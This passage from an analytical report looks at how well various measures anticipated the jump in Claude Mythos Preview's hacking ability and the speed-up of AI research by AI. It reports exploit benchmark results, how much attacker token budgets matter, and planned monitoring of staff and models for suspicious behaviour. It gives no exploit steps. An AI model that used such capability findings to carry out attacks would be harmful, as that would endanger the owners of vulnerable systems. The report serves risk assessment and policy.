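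AISI's networks were also easier than most real targets. They had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Other tests use flaws that researchers had already found in real software. The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, using figures from *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) and Anthropic's system card.

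| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing a described flaw | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym | Running unauthorised code | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitBench | Running any code the attacker chooses | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| Firefox 147 | A working exploit | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |

Mythos Preview was only moderately better at showing that a flaw exists, as measured by CyberGym, but it was more than ten times as successful at turning flaws into exploits on ExploitGym.

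The test's creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym can be exploited in the required way. Counting only those flaws would raise Mythos Preview's success rate from 17% to about 27%. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits used the same two flaws, so that result is less impressive than the count might suggest. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, it still did better than the older models. Altogether, Mythos Preview could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and did so unreliably.

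The amount of money taken is an even less stable measure. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, largely because it was the only one to succeed on every contract. With only 12 contracts, one valuable target can determine much of the result.

AISI also calculates time horizons for its separate exercises, as METR does for software, but focuses on an 80% success rate. AISI timed specialists on just over a third of the exercises and used expert estimates for the rest, according to its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Only six exercises would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could not find the model's limit.

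These tests mostly measure what a model can do alone, which is a better guide to the real danger in hacking than in biology. A model with the right software can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, while a novice who gets a good virology answer still has to do the laboratory work. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This is a company anecdote with no comparison group, but it suggests that the user's skill mattered much less than it did in the Active Site trial.

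### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed about as good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, combined about fifteen hacking tests into an index similar to Epoch's general one. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

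The models had looked closer than they were because several of the tests first used to compare them were nearly saturated, and because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. In AISI's tests, a newer version completed the network "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, while the earlier version and GPT-5.5 each completed it in three. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

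The index mostly measures exploitation. Epoch AI knew of no test of finding flaws in source code that was hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at how many flaws organisations were recording. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

That increase could come from more searching as well as from a better model. Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use, and a company that searches much harder with the same tool will find more flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and found several dozen problems, including a flaw that people had missed for 27 years. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

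The best evidence against a leap in the ability to find flaws comes from curl, a widely used library for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Alternatively, curl may have had few flaws left after so much checking, in which case we can infer little from the result about ordinary software.

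Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. In Anthropic's own work, contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. These improvements could save experts a lot of time even if an older model would have found the same flaws. Epoch AI concludes that the leap in exploiting flaws was real but the gain in finding them is uncertain, which seems the fairest reading of the evidence.

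### What each measure showed before April

The table separates what people outside Anthropic could have known before the announcement from what became public with it or later.

| Measure | Public before 7 April 2026 | Public only from 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of AGI | 2031 (Metaculus, 2025) and 2047 (AI Impacts, 2023) | Experts' conditional date of 2050 (survey of April and May) |
| Overall time horizon | About 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (added 20 February) | An early Mythos Preview, with a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable (8 May) |
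| Capability index | Faster growth since April 2024 | Anthropic's own index rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before (7 April) |
| Training compute | No published figure for Anthropic's latest models | Most Claude models of 2026 below 10^26 operations (December) |
| Revenue | Sales of earlier models | Partners' early use covered by free credits (from 7 April) |
| Hacking evaluations | Task length doubling every 5 months (July 2025) or 5.7 months (by 3 April 2026) | AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months (May); exploitation 7 months ahead of trend (11 June) |

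The hacking evaluations gave by far the best warning. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, July 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks and found that the length of task models could complete was doubling about every five months. The best models then succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert six minutes. A later study by Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and ten professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and a horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. gentic.news reported the findings on 3 April 2026, days before the Mythos announcement, in *AI Offensive Cybersecurity Capabilities Double Every 5.7 Months, Matching METR's AI Timelines*.

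The two studies found similar rates of progress but different levels of ability. Working back from three hours at Lyptus's rate gives about an hour and a quarter for July 2025, more than ten times Peters's six minutes. The tasks and test conditions evidently affect the results a great deal, and so does the token budget. GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus raised its budget from two million tokens per task to ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase is equivalent to about ten months of progress, and a determined attacker may be willing to pay for the extra tokens.

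There were other public signs. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3 Codex as its first model with "High" hacking ability, a classification that Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes as a precaution. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports a notable jump in ability with Opus 4.6 in February. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* discussed AI hacking mostly in hypothetical terms, while the 2026 edition described real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by states.

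This evidence gave good reason to expect professional-level hacking soon, but little reason to expect such a jump in exploitation. In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". Cheng and colleagues say that no public exploitation test was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. ExploitBench and ExploitGym became available over the following weeks. AISI had better information than the public, because in February it had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat even the faster trend.

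Whether the jump broke the trend depends on what people measure. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi quotes Scott Alexander's observation that the best Cybench score had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months, and that any steady improvement can look sudden on a test with a high enough pass mark. Zvi accepts the point about charts but thinks a large jump in what hackers can do in practice is still a surprise that matters. Both can be right, because attacks can suddenly start to work even if the underlying skill improves steadily, and defenders need to know when that happens.

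General measures of ability gave some indication of hacking ability. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic didn't specifically train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability followed from improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees the same pattern more widely. A 12-hour time horizon, measured on tasks that included cybersecurity, was therefore a reason to check what models could do to real software. But no one had established how long a time horizon on general software work implies dangerous hacking ability.

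Even after the announcement, estimates of Mythos Preview's general time horizon based on capability scores varied widely. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted 16 hours. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post, converted the jump in Anthropic's index into 2.86 doublings from a starting point of 12 hours and got 87 hours. The index was uncertain because most of the tests behind it were too easy for the model. Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on the start date chosen.

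It is also unclear how much the index result reflects AI as a whole. Zvi describes an analysis by Naam in which Claude models had consistently scored well below OpenAI's on a common scale until Mythos Preview moved narrowly ahead. By that account, Anthropic caught up quickly while the best available AI kept improving at its earlier pace. A general index could then have shown normal progress during a major change in hacking ability.

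Training compute might have given an earlier clue if outsiders had known it. Zvi attributes much of the jump to Anthropic's success in training a larger model, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* likewise expected a larger model to depart from the trend. A regulator who knew about the training run could have guessed that an unusually strong model was coming, though not that exploitation would improve most. It is not publicly known whether Mythos Preview used more than 10^26 operations in training.

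Revenue could not have served as a warning, because the ability existed before Anthropic sold the model to anyone. Forecasts of AGI were no more useful, because they concern a different event. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* calls the question of whether Mythos is AGI a red herring, because AI can do harm without being AGI. Marcus suspected that the model was overhyped and Zvi took it very seriously, but both thought it fell short of human-level AI as most people define it. A government that used the Metaculus date of 2031 as its deadline to prepare for dangerous hacking would have been about five years late.

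Public measures also cover unreleased models poorly. Some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, while the public could not test it. METR and Epoch AI tested it before the announcement, but they needed Anthropic's cooperation to do so. Anthropic based its decision to restrict the model on its own tests, and a less cautious developer with the same results could have released it.

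### Removing hacking material from training

Restricting access works only while few developers have such a model. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind. AISI found that on its separate exercises, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose its users or redirect their requests, so to limit misuse it has to change the model itself.

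InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, explains that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these precautions. Moonshot says the model kept its general programming skill.

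The result shows that a developer can change a dangerous ability at least partly independently of general skill. Two versions of a model could use nearly the same compute and write ordinary code equally well, yet differ in how well they hack. Both would fall on the same side of a compute threshold, and their scores on a general index might barely differ. Only a hacking test would show that the filtered version failed 19% of tasks, compared with 9.5% for the unfiltered one.

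However, InternetUA reports that, according to Moonshot, the filtered model was still better at hacking than its predecessor. The precautions therefore limited the growth of this ability but did not reverse it. This fits Anthropic's account that hacking skill is largely a by-product of better coding and reasoning, which a developer cannot filter out without making the model less useful.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would push hacking ability beyond what already exists, a more modest goal than making the model harmless. Filtering may also be easier to undo than a restriction on access. Once the weights were public in November, anyone with enough computing power and suitable data could train the model further on the material Moonshot had left out. The 81% score does not show how much hacking ability that would restore.

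## AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies increasingly use AI in their own research, creating a feedback loop in which better systems do more of the research that produces their successors. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company has not reached that point, but that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter on average as they did from 2021 to 2025.

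Faster AI research would increase risk even if the research itself harmed nobody. AI would sooner be able to help with biological weapons, hack more effectively and do other dangerous things, leaving people less time to prepare.

### Why automating most of the work may not be enough

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Writing code, fixing bugs and watching over training runs take 80 of them, and choosing what to try and waiting for experiments take the other 20. If AI did the first 80 days' work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it would go five times as fast and no faster. The earlier formula, 1 / (1 − s), gave the speed of a project when AI does a share s of the work instantly. If AI is only k times as fast as people, the project runs

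1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast as before.

| Share of the work AI does | If AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

The formula may be too pessimistic, because researchers can change how they work. If code takes almost no effort to write, they can write more of it to plan experiments better and so run fewer. But they would still need chips for the remaining experiments, and AI that writes code quickly doesn't provide those chips.

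Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. As a made-up example, suppose each step of progress makes research 1.5 times as fast but the next step 1.2 times as hard. If the first step takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months, then 7.7, then 6.1. If the steps kept shrinking at that rate, any number of them would fit into five years, so something else would have to stop the process. If the two numbers were swapped, each step would take 25% longer than the last, and progress would keep slowing.

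### Faster researchers and faster progress

Companies often report how much AI helps their staff, but a large gain in staff productivity can produce a much smaller gain in the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

AI progress comes partly from using more training compute and partly from better algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, each contributes a threefold gain in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold. That would ordinarily take three years, so research on algorithms has to go three times as fast.

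Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so that the speed of research is proportional to

√(labour × compute for experiments).

Tripling the speed with the same compute then takes nine times as much labour. The table applies these assumptions to other cases.

| Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of research on algorithms | Speed-up of AI progress |
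|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra thinks researchers might now need a speed-up of about ten times to sustain a doubled pace, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She stresses that the figure is very uncertain. It is also a demanding standard, because a tenfold speed-up means that each researcher does ten days of thinking, reading and coding every day, which helps far more than having ten times as many colleagues.

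These assumptions help in interpreting two widely discussed figures. Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that staff felt about four times as productive with the model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, read literally, this means Anthropic would value the model as much as having its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour. Even on that reading, the table implies progress only 1.5 times as fast.

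The other figure is the eightfold rise in code. In a July note, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the rise implies coding agents alone have made researchers more than twice as fast, if today's lines of code are as good and as concise as the old ones. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. A twofold speed-up would raise the pace of progress by only about a fifth, which would be hard to detect.

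### A human job or a rate of progress

OpenAI describes its goals for automated research in terms of human jobs. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had succeeded. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which would advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

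The "research intern" milestone is easy to picture but hard to check, because OpenAI cited its own measurements without naming a test or a passing score. The phrase "can carry out" also doesn't specify how often the AI must succeed. Over half of its agents' recent successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved human intervention, and those tasks are much shorter than a few days.

The comparison with an intern also leaves out quantity. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Hundreds of cheap copies of an intern could matter more than one excellent researcher. But high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, so people still did the work that may limit overall progress. OpenAI expects progress to rise more slowly than its figures for code and agent use.

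Under the policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. The first is if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress that probably results from automating AI research.

The acceleration route has several conditions:

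- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, meaning two years' worth of baseline progress in a single year.
- The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering is a substantial cause of the doubling, rather than more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
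- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring "even greater acceleration".

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to pursue ambitious security research and test its models' alignment systematically. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders could not use its systems to help cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard if others don't.

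### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up a company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

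*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing its access to information from Anthropic as unprecedented. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute. But METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline requests.

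METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The comparison assumes that a point represents about the same amount of progress in both periods.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The company may also have been catching up, since its index had grown comparatively slowly before and the same recent growth would look like a smaller acceleration at a company that had been growing faster. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that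 overfitting, in which a model improves more on benchmarks than on other tasks, could also have inflated the figure.

Considering all the evidence, most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) led with the simpler claim that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks, which matters because METR's own tests had found AI much weaker at work that needs judgement.

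AI's share of the speed-up is harder to determine. METR's guess is about 80%, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. New methods can speed up progress without any AI doing research. For instance, Epoch AI linked the acceleration of 2024 to the arrival of reasoning models.

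If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. That help would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 / 1.2).

In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, staff estimated the speed-up from AI at up to 12 times. METR gave these estimates little weight because people had answered without much thought. Cotra finds it striking that they are close to the tenfold speed-up she calculated. I would not make much of the similarity, because her calculation allows a wide range and people are poor judges of their own speed.

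METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major training tasks on their own. If its main estimate is right, AI and some other factors together roughly doubled the pace of progress well before AI could replace the researchers.

The public can't check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", with the stated aim of withholding information that could speed up other developers. The redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't verify its reported view that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The index result and its weaknesses are public, but METR's confidence rests largely on other evidence.

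### A jump or a steeper slope

Claude Mythos Preview may also have been a single large leap, after which Anthropic's progress continued much as before. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year. If one exceptional model adds six extra points, the index gains 21 that year, and progress appears 1.4 times as fast. If the index gains 15 again the next year, a forecast that extended the faster trend will be too high, even though the research process never changed.

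Mowshowitz thinks this was a defensible reading of Anthropic's public models, whose scores fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in the rate of progress. But scores from unreleased models in METR's report keep rising faster than the old trend after the jump, which rules out a single jump with no other change.

There could still have been both a jump and a smaller acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with help from Claude Opus 5.5. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay suspects the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double.

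There are too few models on the chart to settle the matter. But the choice affects whether the threshold is met, since a slope of 1.63 falls short of a doubling and 1.9 is arguably close enough. It also affects forecasts. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. dprkay says growth might slow instead, because reinforcement learning may already use so much of the training compute that its share cannot double again, and because companies can afford only a few more doublings in AI spending per researcher.

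### Anthropic's announcement of 10 November

Anthropic's public position changed quickly that autumn. In August it had reported that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

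METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

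The uncertainty range is 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. Still, "less than two" would give readers a different impression from "about two, and possibly more".

In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the passage. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall pace of progress instead of results from current models.

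One day earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that the company did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card assesses a single model, while the prospectus describes where the company expects its research to go.

It makes sense that the policy allows a decision based on expectations, because by the time test scores reveal a faster trend, the research behind them is months old. But expectations are much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not specify which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts for future models were among the evidence it had METR leave out. Claims in a prospectus are also harder to interpret, because a company has legal reasons to list its risks fully, and news that its research is accelerating may attract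 investors.

Cotra thinks the company was too cautious. On 6 November she concluded from the public report and the policy's wording that observed progress had already crossed the threshold. That seems a fair reading of METR's central estimate, although the interval easily allows for a slower pace.

### Google DeepMind's different account

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI research, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and investment in its organisation, according to Decrypt.

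In an interview published on 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term is used loosely here to mean AI helping to build its successors.

Both accounts could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might contribute a great deal just to keep progress at its old pace, and that contribution would not show up in a steady index. The company's models may also have become more useful in the weeks between the report and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu's account may have been more enthusiastic than the one in his company's safety report.

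The steady index is stronger evidence against a speed-up than the fact that 88% of code changes still needed a person, because the index measures results. Google may therefore really have accelerated less than Anthropic, perhaps because its models were less useful to its researchers or because it was moving faster to begin with. But each company uses its own index, and METR's 1.4 for all developers together suggests that Anthropic's experience was not typical.

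Publishing more of the underlying figures would help to explain such differences. Anthropic has proposed publishing measures of AI-led research, oversight and compute use, and OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Figures on how much research AI leads would show whether people still do the 20% that holds back the other 80%. Figures on oversight matter because people could lose track of the work as it speeds up, even if nothing goes wrong at first.

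OpenAI's experience in August is a good argument for reporting compute use. When it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the lost compute, so the total hardly changed. Anyone who knew only about the restriction would have expected a much bigger slowdown.

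### Which kind of measure would have flagged the change sooner

METR's dividing line for the acceleration is October 2025. The table shows when evidence of each kind became public in 2026.

| Published | Comparisons with human work | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's staff report fourfold productivity | Anthropic's index rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before |
| August | | Anthropic puts the AI speed-up at less than 2 times |
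| September | OpenAI declares the research intern reached | Anthropic estimates at least 1.5 times |
| November | Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers | METR finds 1.9 times, and Anthropic declares its threshold met |

The index gave a public sign of acceleration five months before OpenAI declared its intern milestone. Anthropic's threshold would still not have been met in November if it had depended only on replacing the company's researchers. METR (2026) had raised this weakness in May, criticising Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI might greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR also thought the report's staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much about risk.

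A job milestone can still be useful for planning. OpenAI announced its intern goal about a year ahead, which gave anyone who took it seriously a date to prepare for. But the goal described what a system should be able to do, so nobody could have used it to estimate how much faster research would go.

Any measure of pace takes time to detect a change. Suppose the index that normally rises 15 points a year starts rising twice as fast. After three months the best model is only about four points above the old trend, which one unusually good model could explain. The gap is between seven and eight points after six months and 15 after a year. Because it also takes time to turn research into a finished model, a company could be working at double speed for most of a year before the index made this clear. April's wide range, from 1.86 to 4.3, is typical of early estimates from an index.

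Records of how researchers work can change before the index of AI progress does. At OpenAI, the total running time of agents overtook human working time within a few months, and staff stopped coming to some of the sessions where colleagues had helped them fix their experiments. These changes can't establish that progress has doubled, since even a fourfold gain in researchers' speed might raise the pace of progress by only half. But they would have been a good reason to examine the index closely before its trend was clear. A threshold that used both measures could require outside review when the working records change sharply, and stricter safeguards once the index confirms that progress has sped up.
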